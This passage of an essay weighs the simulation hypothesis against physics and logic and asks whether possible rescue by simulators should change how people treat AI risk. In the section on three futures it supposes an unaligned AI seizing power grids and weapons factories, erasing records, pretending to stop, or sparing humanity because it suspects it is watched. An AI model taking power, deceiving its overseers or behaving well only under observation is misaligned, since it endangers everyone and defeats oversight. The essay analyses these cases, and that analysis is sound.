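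Bostrom's first reply is that simulators could use quantum computers, which don't have to write out all those numbers. Greene argues more generally that to show we aren't simulated, Ringel and Kovrizhin would have to show that no computer could produce our observations of these systems, not just that none could simulate the systems themselves. A physicist who measures such a material sees readings on a screen, and simulators might be able to supply believable readings without following every electron.

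Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, makes a broader argument based on energy. He estimates the minimum requirements of three simulations using two principles. One limits how much information a region of space can hold based on its surface area, and the other sets the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit. Two of the simulations include detail down to the Planck length, about 10^-35 metres, below which current physics probably fails.

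| What is simulated | Information | Energy needed to store it | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe, full detail | 3.5 × 10^124 bits | 9 × 10^101 joules | About 3 × 10^30 times the energy in the visible universe |
| Earth, full detail | 10^75 bits | 3 × 10^52 joules | Roughly the energy in all the matter of a star cluster |
| Earth, reduced detail | 1.7 × 10^51 bits | 4 × 10^28 joules | The Sun's output in two minutes |

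An advanced civilization could afford the energy in the last row, but Vazza thinks the simulation would be hopelessly slow. He chose its level of detail by considering neutrinos, particles that can pass through the whole planet. The most energetic one that anyone has detected had a wavelength of about 10^-23 metres. To follow such a particle, a computer would have to update the Earth every 4 × 10^-32 seconds. Even a black hole used as a computer, the fastest kind that known physics allows, would need between 1.3 million and 100 million years to simulate one second. (Vazza gives the lower figure as 14 million years, but the number of seconds he calculates comes to 1.3 million.)

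Bostrom answers that Vazza misses the point, because a simulation doesn't have to be complete. Edge and Brown (2026) replied to Vazza in a commentary in the same journal. Their essay *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* argues that simulators need to produce experiences, not a planet. A video game doesn't model the molecules in a wall, yet a car that hits the wall still crashes. *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe from a Biological Point of View* likewise proposes a simulation that computes events only as observers need them.

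Vazza had considered a simulation of experiences alone, and he accepts that his limits might not apply if it covered only one person's brain. But he argues that if many people share a world and do experiments in it, their results have to agree, so the simulators would soon need a model of the Earth down to very small scales. Edge and Brown object that he asserts this without showing it. They seem to be right about the neutrinos, because detectors register very few of those that cross the Earth. Simulators could invent those few detections and ignore the rest of the neutrinos.

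The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has a better objection to simulating only what people notice. *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) summarizes her argument that small events often have large effects, so a program can't leave them out. Climate models, for example, can't represent everything that happens within a few kilometres, and scientists get the missing parts roughly right only because they can check the models against real weather. Hossenfelder asks what program could recognize conscious beings, work out what they are about to look at, and fill in the details without ever contradicting itself.

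Bostrom answers that the simulators could read observers' brains, since these are part of the simulation, and see where people were about to look. A superintelligence could then invent the details and repair any inconsistencies. This is plausible but vague, since nobody knows how to write such a program. Hossenfelder has identified a gap in the case for simulations that need little computing power, though she hasn't shown that a mature civilization couldn't fill it.

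Vazza's conclusion also depends on how long simulators are willing to wait. He considers a version in which the computer updates the Earth only about every 10^-20 seconds, roughly the shortest time measured in a laboratory. Simulating one second would then take 40 to 10,000 seconds, so simulating a century would take 4,000 to 1 million years. He still counts this as a failure, but the people inside the simulation would not notice the delay, and a civilization that expected to last billions of years might accept it.

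The limits might also be different in base reality. Vazza generated a million imaginary universes with randomly chosen physical constants and found some, with constants many orders of magnitude different from ours, in which the reduced simulation of the Earth would run in real time on the equivalent of one nuclear reactor. He compares us to conscious characters in the video game *Pac-Man*, who could never work out from their maze that our world has gravity or a third dimension. He says the hypothesis can't be tested if the simulators' laws of physics are entirely unlike ours.

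When Edge and Brown's commentary appeared, Vazza (2026) wrote on Mastodon that he stood by his result and had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test. The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Vazza has a strong argument against a complete simulation of our world by people whose universe has the same physics as ours, but Bostrom had already said in 2003 that such a simulation was infeasible without radically new physics.

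### The argument from undecidability

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), Faizal, Krauss and colleagues argue from logic that no computer of any size could simulate our universe. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent set of axioms is rich enough for arithmetic, and a computer could list the axioms, then some true statements can't be proved from them. Faizal and colleagues expect that a complete theory of gravity and quantum mechanics would have axioms like this. Computation then couldn't derive some physical facts, perhaps including the exact microscopic states of black holes. They propose that something in nature settles these facts without computing them. A simulation can only compute, so it would leave these facts out, and Faizal and colleagues conclude that our universe can't be a simulation.

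Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that this confuses proving things about a system with running it. His example is the Game of Life, a program in which squares on a grid switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. No general method can determine whether a starting pattern will ever settle down, yet any laptop can compute the next step. Our universe would be impossible to simulate only if moving from one moment to the next required solving an undecidable problem, and nobody has found a process that does.

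Redden's reply is correct, though it is a short comment that began as a personal project. Faizal and colleagues support their proposal with a list of undecidable problems in physics, such as whether a quantum system has an energy gap above its lowest state. The theorem behind that example proves that no single procedure gives the right answer for every possible system, which doesn't imply that any particular system behaves in a way a computer couldn't imitate.

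Even physics that no computer could reproduce would not prove that we live outside a simulation. All the measurements people ever make will form a finite list of numbers, and a computer can print any finite list, so the simulators would only have to find one that convinced us.

### How simulators could defeat a test

Bostrom suggests that simulators who didn't want us to know we were in a simulation could alter instrument readings, the files in which scientists store them, and the memories of anyone who had seen something odd. He points out that our own brains do something similar every night, when they usually keep us from realizing that we are dreaming, even if the dream is bizarre.

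If few simulated worlds would show traces of being simulated, finding none is very weak evidence that we are not in one. For example, if you start with a one-third credence that we are simulated, and think that one simulated world in a hundred would have shown clear traces by now, finding none lowers your credence from 33.3% to 33.1%. Greene concludes that no experiment could show that we are not simulated, because everything we observed could be part of the program. Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, also holds that we can't know we aren't in a simulation.

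Greene thinks a positive result would be conclusive, because an abnormality would show that we are in a simulation whether it was real or faked by the simulators. But the abnormality could also have a natural cause. For example, grainy space or a background field could produce a pattern in cosmic rays. Bostrom would expect reports of "glitches in the Matrix" even in base reality, because people hallucinate, misremember and lie. He thinks these are the most likely explanations even if we are in a simulation.

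### Could a successful test be dangerous?

Greene advises against experiments to find out whether we live in a simulation. He compares them to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. If the gun doesn't fire, you have learned very little, and if it does, you are dead. Similarly, we would learn almost nothing from an experiment that found no trace of a simulation. An experiment that did find a trace might change the course of human history, which would spoil the simulation for anyone using it to study how unsimulated people behave. The simulators might then terminate it.

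Possible exceptions are simulators who want to know what people do when they find out, and simulators who run the simulation for entertainment and would enjoy the surprise. Simulators might even reward us for the discovery, although Greene knows of nobody who has seriously defended the experiments on that ground. Philosophical arguments about simulations should be safe because people in base reality would think of the same ones, so they wouldn't make our history diverge from theirs.

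The most common objection Greene hears is that his reasoning is Pascal's Wager, the argument that you should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. He answers that he relies only on finite losses and on a specific possibility that can be given a probability. The defence works, but it makes his conclusion depend on how likely that possibility is.

Termination over such a discovery may be quite unlikely, because simulators who wanted an accurate history could more easily alter the experiment's data. In base reality, the cosmic-ray experiment would presumably find no trace of a simulation, so if a simulated experiment was about to find one, altering its data would bring the history back into line with the real one. Greene's worry that changes make a simulation less relevant therefore doesn't apply to this change. The danger comes mainly from simulators who notice the discovery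 too late or find it harder to change a few files than to start again.

Bostrom agrees that we probably shouldn't perform a decisive test, but he doubts that anyone can design one. He compares trying to hack the simulation to banging two rocks together to set off a nuclear explosion. He thinks the attempt would fail, and that it would be even more foolish to try if it could succeed.

Neukart and colleagues propose a test that would be riskier by Greene's standards. They suggest building a simulation whose inhabitants might build their own, and watching how the chain develops. If each computer is smaller than the universe it simulates and obeys the same physics, the chain should eventually run out of computing power and halt, unless an outside programmer intervenes. They think we might be able to observe this. But a simulator who added memory to keep the program running might still do nothing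 to save us from an AI.

### Does it matter that the hypothesis can't be refuted?

Hossenfelder has called the simulation hypothesis pseudoscience. Bostrom replies that it is testable in the sense that some possible observations, including indirect evidence about how often civilizations mature, would make it more or less likely. He doubts that any simple experiment could settle the question soon, but says most theoretical science would fail that standard too.

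David Wood recalls that the physicist Ernst Mach refused to believe in atoms because nobody could observe them. Mach was wrong, and early in the 20th century experiments on tiny grains drifting in water persuaded most of the remaining doubters. This is a good reason not to dismiss an idea just because nobody can test it yet. But atomic theory predicted how far those grains should drift, whereas the hypothesis that we live in a simulation whose operators hide all the evidence predicts only what we would see if we weren't in one.

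Critics who call a claim untestable may mean that it is untestable in practice or in principle. A claim is untestable in practice if an observation would bear on it but nobody can make that observation. For example, if our world runs on a grid far finer than 10^-27 metres, a particle much more energetic than any available to us might reveal it. A claim is untestable in principle if no observation could count for or against it. Vazza puts claims about simulators with entirely different physics in this group, and the claim that we live in a simulation that will never show any trace belongs there too.

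People can also have plenty of observations but disagree about how probable each hypothesis makes them, and so disagree about how strongly the observations favour one hypothesis over another. Bostrom's indirect evidence partly has this problem. If our civilization came close to technological maturity, simulations would look more likely, but people would still dispute how much more likely, because that depends on whether mature civilizations want to run them.

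If observations can't decide the matter, much depends on how probable the hypothesis was to begin with. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks simulation scenarios start with a low probability because they are sceptical scenarios. He compares them to a world that is exactly like ours until today, but where everything turns into plum jam tomorrow. All our evidence is compatible with that world, but nobody should take it seriously. Chalmers thinks the comparison is unfair because most of our beliefs would still be true in a good simulation.

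### What three futures would show

The intervention claim is harder to test than the simulation hypothesis. A message in the sky could convince us that we are simulated without revealing whether its author would stop an unaligned AI. We also can't test the claim directly until such an AI exists.

If advanced AI turns out well, the outcome could be explained without simulators. Developers may have found reliable ways to align it, governments may have enforced sensible rules, or the problem may have been easier than people feared. If no dangerous unaligned AI ever arises, the claim that simulators would stop one remains untested.

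A good outcome from AI could be slight evidence for simulators who quietly prevent disasters. Suppose you give such simulators a 4% probability, and think that AI would certainly go well with them and had an 80% chance of going well without them. A good outcome should then raise your 4% to 5%. If you had thought the chance without them was only 10%, your 4% should rise to 29%. But you would also have to consider that you had overestimated the danger, as with the Cold War near-misses.

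Now suppose an AI has taken over power grids and weapons factories and is plainly about to kill everyone, but it stops, and engineers search for months without finding out why. This could be strong evidence of rescue. Suppose you again start at 4% and think protective simulators would stop the AI in this unexplained way half the time. If an AI would stop for no discoverable reason in only one in a thousand takeovers without protective simulators, the likelihood ratio is 500 and your credence rises to 95%. If that would happen in one in twenty, the ratio is 10 and your credence rises to 29%.

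Nobody knows which of these figures is more accurate, because no AI takeovers have happened. If one began and then stopped, there could be explanations other than simulators stepping in. Programs often fail for reasons their makers can't find, and an AI in control of the world's computers might have erased the records. A rival AI or a secret government program might have sabotaged it, or it might be pretending to have stopped. It might also have spared us because it suspected that somebody was watching, which would look just like a rescue even if we were in base reality.

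Some observations would be difficult to explain in any of these ways. For example, copies of the AI on unconnected machines with different kinds of chips might all stop at the same instant, while every other program on those machines kept running. It would be even more striking if the AI failed every time someone restarted it, although the hardware worked perfectly. Engineers could then run a harmless program that needed just as much computing power. If that program also failed, the simulators might only be saving resources, but if it worked, they would seem to object to what the AI was doing. However, restarting an AI that had just tried to kill everyone would be far too dangerous to justify the test.

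Even if we saw simulators stop an unaligned AI, we would not know that they had human-like values. They might have stopped it because they wanted to watch us for longer, or because they were testing it and it had failed. To learn more about their values, we would have to see what they did next.

A rescue might also leave no evidence. If the simulators rewound the world by a month and made the AI's developers more careful, nobody would remember the takeover, and AI would seem to have gone well without intervention. Simulators who run our world for research would have a particular reason to hide a rescue, because an obvious miracle would reveal to everyone that the world is simulated, and Greene's argument suggests that this could ruin their data.

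In the last of the three futures, the AI kills everyone. This would disprove the claim that simulators would stop the AI, but no human would be left alive to find out. The AI might know, and so might the simulators. If the dead woke up in an afterlife, they would learn that they had been simulated and that their simulators had let the AI kill them.

People could discover that the claim was false only if some of them survived. Even the survivors could still believe that simulators prevent complete extinction, and they might take their own survival as evidence.

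The claim is therefore testable in principle, since some possible events would strongly support it and others would disprove it. But in practice we can't arrange a test that would be safe to fail, and without agreed likelihoods we couldn't say how much most results should change our minds.

### Tests that don't require a catastrophe

The related claim that an AI behaves better if it believes in simulators is much easier to test, because researchers can study it whether or not any simulators exist. *A testable framework for AI alignment* proposes comparing its full story about simulators with each part of the story alone, with control versions, and with existing safety methods.

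We could eventually get indirect evidence about the simulators' values too. If our civilization solved alignment, we would have a reason to think that similar civilizations often do, and therefore that more simulators have human-like values. If our descendants then simulated worlds like ours, and regularly stopped unaligned AIs in them and saved the people, they would be an actual example of simulators who behave as the intervention claim requires. One example would not prove much about our own simulators, but it would be far better than guessing their motives. We could get this evidence only after surviving the danger from unaligned AI.

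## Should the possibility of rescue change how people treat AI risk?

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unaligned AI will kill everyone if nobody outside our world interferes, and that simulators would prevent one such catastrophe in twenty. The risk is then 9.5%. Safety work also becomes 5% less valuable, because the simulators would have prevented one in twenty of the catastrophes it prevents. For example, a research programme that halved the risk would lower it by 4.75 percentage points, rather than the 5 points it would without simulators.

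Much higher chances of rescue would still leave a serious risk:

| Chance that simulators would prevent a catastrophe | Remaining risk | Average deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 800 million |
| 5% | 9.5% | 760 million |
| 17% | 8.3% | 664 million |
| One third | 6.7% | 533 million |
| 99% | 0.1% | 8 million |

Someone with a one-third credence in the simulation hypothesis can hope for nothing better than the fourth row, even if they are certain that any simulators would save us.

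These figures are also too optimistic if kind simulators are rarer when alignment is harder. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and the chance of rescue is 9%. If it is hard, the risk is 18% and the chance of rescue is 1%. The averages are still 10% and 5%, but most catastrophes happen when rescue is unlikely, so simulators would prevent only 1.8% of them.

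Wrongly relying on rescue would be far worse than taking unnecessary precautions. Suppose some precautions would halve the 10% risk of extinction, and paying for them is as bad as a one-in-10,000 chance of everyone dying. That is an average of 800,000 deaths, so these are very expensive precautions. But if we skip them and no simulators intervene, we accept an extra 5 percentage points of extinction risk, which is 500 times as bad as wasting the money. Skipping them makes sense only if the chance of rescue is above 99.8%. Simulators can rescue us only if we are simulated, so anyone with even a 1% doubt that we are must put the chance of rescue at 99% or less.

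### Would less of the future be at stake?

The simulation hypothesis could change people's priorities even if nobody expected a rescue. Many people worry about extinction partly because it would prevent all the lives that might follow over billions of years. If our simulation will end soon anyway, those lives were never going to happen.

Brian Tomasik, whose main concern is reducing suffering, develops this argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016). A civilization can run many short simulations with the computing power that one long simulation takes, so most simulated copies of us probably have little future ahead of them. In those copies, an attempt to improve life a million years from now achieves nothing, but an act that helps someone today still works. Tomasik compares the value of long-term work, L, with the value of short-term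 work, S:

L/S = T × D / (E/N + F)

- E is the amount of conscious experience on Earth over the next century or two.
- N is the amount of experience that an average civilization's computers will eventually produce.
- F is roughly the share of that eventual experience that belongs to simulated planets at our stage, shortly before they colonize space.
- T is how much more it matters to influence a given amount of experience in the far future, where experiences may be more intense and easier to control.
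- D is a discount for how much harder it is to influence the far future.

Tomasik guesses that T is 10,000 and D is one thousandth, and suggests that E/N may be less than 10^-30. If nobody simulates planets like ours, F is zero and long-term work is at least 10^31 times as valuable as short-term work. If F is one millionth, as Tomasik guesses, E/N is too small to matter and the ratio falls to 10 million. The size of the future does not affect this ratio because a civilization with twice as much computing power has twice as much future to influence but also runs twice as many simulations of planets like ours, which halves the chance that we are the originals.

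The inputs are very uncertain. Tomasik gets F by assuming that one ten-thousandth of future experience is in simulations of the past, and that 1% of those simulations cover a period like ours. The discount D includes a factor of ten because we often can't tell whether an act will help or harm people in the far future, and a factor of 100 because later generations may undo what we achieve. Tomasik notes that the second factor may be smaller for people trying to prevent extinction. Dropping it raises the ratio to a billion. Long-term work still looks far more valuable on these guesses, though other guesses could reverse the result.

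According to Tomasik, the argument works even if the simulation hypothesis has a probability of only 1% or 0.01%. But this depends on counting what all your copies do. If there are astronomically many copies of you and they all make the same choice, one kind act today happens astronomically many times. By contrast, someone who counts only the effects in their own world, and is two-thirds confident that nobody runs such simulations, should still think long-term work is more than 10^30 times as valuable as short-term work. Tomasik concedes that this reply might work for people who consider themselves to be only one of their copies. The essay also quotes Michael Vassar's joke that if you think you are Napoleon, and everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, you should still act like Napoleon, because your actions matter a lot if you are right.

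The argument also affects the case for reducing AI risk less than the case for other long-term causes. An AI catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are alive now, so preventing one has short-term benefits too. Prevention would save 8 billion lives even in a simulation that ended a century later. The exception is a simulation that will end when advanced AI appears, whether or not the AI is aligned.

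### Would simulators start the world again?

Stafforini (2013), in *The simulation argument and human extinction*, considers how bad extinction would be under each of Bostrom's three options. If almost no civilizations reach maturity, we are probably doomed anyway, so preventing one disaster gains us little. If we are simulated, the simulators will plausibly restart the world soon after its people kill themselves. Stafforini concludes that extinction is about as bad as classical utilitarians suppose only if mature civilizations don't run ancestor-simulations.

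In the discussion that followed, Aron Vallinder pointed out that this hardly changes what we should do. Someone who gives each option a credence of one third should still value preventing extinction at a third of what they had assumed. Even after that large discount, it would still come first if they had thought it thousands of times as important as their other projects.

Even a third is probably too low. The first option allows a civilization to survive for a very long time without maturing, so it doesn't make all our efforts pointless. We would also need to know what the simulators wanted from the first run before expecting a restart. A researcher who has seen how our world ends might move on to a different experiment. Another participant noted that the replacement civilization might achieve less than we would have, and that our extinction would be evidence that these simulators tend to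 create people who wipe themselves out.

Vallinder also suggested that simulators might be running worlds like ours to learn how civilizations avoid disasters. If so, our research on preventing extinction could help people in base reality too. But once the simulators found a strategy that worked, they might shut down all the simulations.

A restart would also not help the people who had died unless the simulators brought them back, so anyone who wants their own children to survive has as much reason as before to prevent a catastrophe.

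### Hanson's advice and Bostrom's

In *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson argues that our decisions should reflect a weighted average of the worlds we might be in, so even a small chance of being simulated should influence us a little. He imagines a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, created so that one guest from the future can attend. The simulation lasts one night and includes only the people in the building and a few others visible from it. A simulated guest would have good reason to keep the visitor from getting bored, but no reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because the guest would never retire and Ethiopia would not exist.

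We don't know that we are at such a party, but Hanson thinks similar behaviour would make sense in many possible simulations. He advises people to live more for today, care less about others, be entertaining, take part in pivotal events and keep famous people interested in them. If simulators might reward good behaviour, he adds, people should also try to live lives the simulators would praise.

The advice to care less about others is based on the possibility that distant people are fake, but this only slightly reduces the value of helping them. If there is a 20% chance that we are simulated, and one simulated world in ten leaves out the people you want to help, then there is a 2% chance that they don't exist, and the expected value of helping them falls by 2%. Tomasik adds that simulators who run huge numbers of worlds containing only you are probably rare, since other simulators would be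 just as likely to choose somebody else.

Some of Hanson's advice supports more caution about AI. He suggests that simulators may prefer worlds that resemble their own history, which led to rich and powerful descendants, so we should want our world to look headed for the same result. A world where an unaligned AI is about to kill everyone would not look like that, at least if the simulators descend from people. Hanson also recommends prolonging any especially interesting event, in case the simulation ends soon after it. Someone who applied this to advanced AI might want to delay its arrival.

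In a March 2001 mailing-list discussion, Hal Finney counted 21 uses of "if" in Hanson's essay and objected that such speculation depends too much on what the simulators want. Bostrom told New Scientist (2002) that anyone who started to change their life because of the simulation hypothesis would be "a mad loony".

In his later FAQ, Bostrom says that Hanson's points may be sound but are weak, and that other considerations partly outweigh them. He recommends brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind to people and animals, just as you should if you are not simulated. His reason in 2003 was that ordinary observation is still our best guide to how simulators have set up our world. If smoke detectors save lives here, they are worth buying whether or not the house is simulated, and the same reasoning applies to AI safety research.

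### What simulators might want us to build

Bostrom makes a possible exception for superintelligence. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, he argues that we should consider what more powerful beings would want from an AI we create. His "cosmic host" consists of the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate all of existence. They might be simulators, distant civilizations, superintelligences or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists because it could arise in several independent ways. For example, even if we are not simulated, an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilizations.

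The members of this host might have norms, much as countries have laws and customs. They could develop norms by dealing with one another directly, or by predicting what others will do and adjusting their own behaviour. The members might also influence places they can't reach, if the beings there care about what happens elsewhere and expect the host to take their behaviour into account.

Bostrom gives both selfish and moral reasons to respect such norms. The host might be able to affect our interests. We might also owe it some consideration, just as a passenger on a sleeper train should leave the window open if everyone else in the compartment has asked for it, even if he is strong enough to close it. If there are moral truths, beings who know far more than we do about everything else may know more about those too.

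Bostrom recommends building a superintelligence that would be a "good cosmic citizen". It would cooperate with the host, respect its norms and contribute to the common good. It might use some resources for its own purposes or ours, but it would not insist on getting its way. If members of the host were in conflict, it might help them make peace. He advises us to approach the host with humility and suggests that ruthlessly trying to maximize our own share could itself be wrong.

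The host may also want us to build superintelligence, since it would be better than we are at working out the norms and acting on them. Bostrom tentatively concludes that the host would dislike delays that made it much more likely we never build one. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, the leading developer stops voluntarily to check its safety measures while competitors catch up. In the other, governments ban all advanced AI models worldwide. He thinks the ban is more likely to become permanent, because public opinion could harden and the agencies enforcing it could grow stronger. If a delay did not carry that risk, the host might prefer that we take the time to solve alignment.

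*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that this framework relies on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AIs want, whether aliens expand through space, and whether such different minds would come to think alike. The objection applies especially to Bostrom's conclusion about delays. A modest and cooperative superintelligence would be safer for us even if there were no host, but hurrying to build one would expose us to a known danger to satisfy a preference we only guess a host has. Simulators also have less reason to want us to hurry, because they could decide when superintelligence appears in our world.

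An AI that pleased the host might not protect humans. Bostrom notes that giving an AI traits the host would like, such as goals that a limited amount of resources would satisfy, could be easier than aligning it fully with human wishes. If developers settled for that, our survival would depend on whether the host's norms protected us, and any simulators among its members have already let billions of people die.

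### Would treating simulated people well be a good sign?

If people create conscious simulated minds, they will face the choices that our own simulators may have faced. Philosophy Bear argues that we then have a selfish reason to treat those minds well. If our simulators have values like ours, our behaviour is evidence of theirs, so if we mistreated simulated people, we should become more worried about how our simulators will treat us.

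The argument uses evidential decision theory, which says that Greene's Margaret should not run her program. Suppose half of all simulators treat simulated people well, and 60% of simulated civilizations treat their own creations the way their simulators treat them. Then, if we are simulated, the chance that our simulators are kind is 60% given that we treat our creations well and 40% given that we treat them badly. For someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that we are simulated, treating our creations well rather than badly raises the chance that we have kind simulators by nearly 7 percentage points. If only 51% of simulated civilizations match their simulators, the increase is less than one point.

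A causal decision theorist would object that treating our own simulated people well doesn't make our simulators any kinder, because their character was settled before they created us. Similarly, kind parents may tend to raise kind children, but nobody can improve their own childhood by being kind to their children. Philosophy Bear acknowledges that evidential decision theory is controversial and calls the case modest.

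Our behaviour could have a causal effect if the simulators were watching and rewarded people who treated simulated minds well. That would be a version of Bostrom's virtuous circle.

Evidential and causal decision theorists can agree that we shouldn't torment conscious simulated people, because the suffering would be bad whatever it implied about our simulators. They would disagree about whether to spend more on those people than their welfare justified. An evidential decision theorist might do so because it would be good news about our simulators, while a causal decision theorist would consider the extra money wasted.
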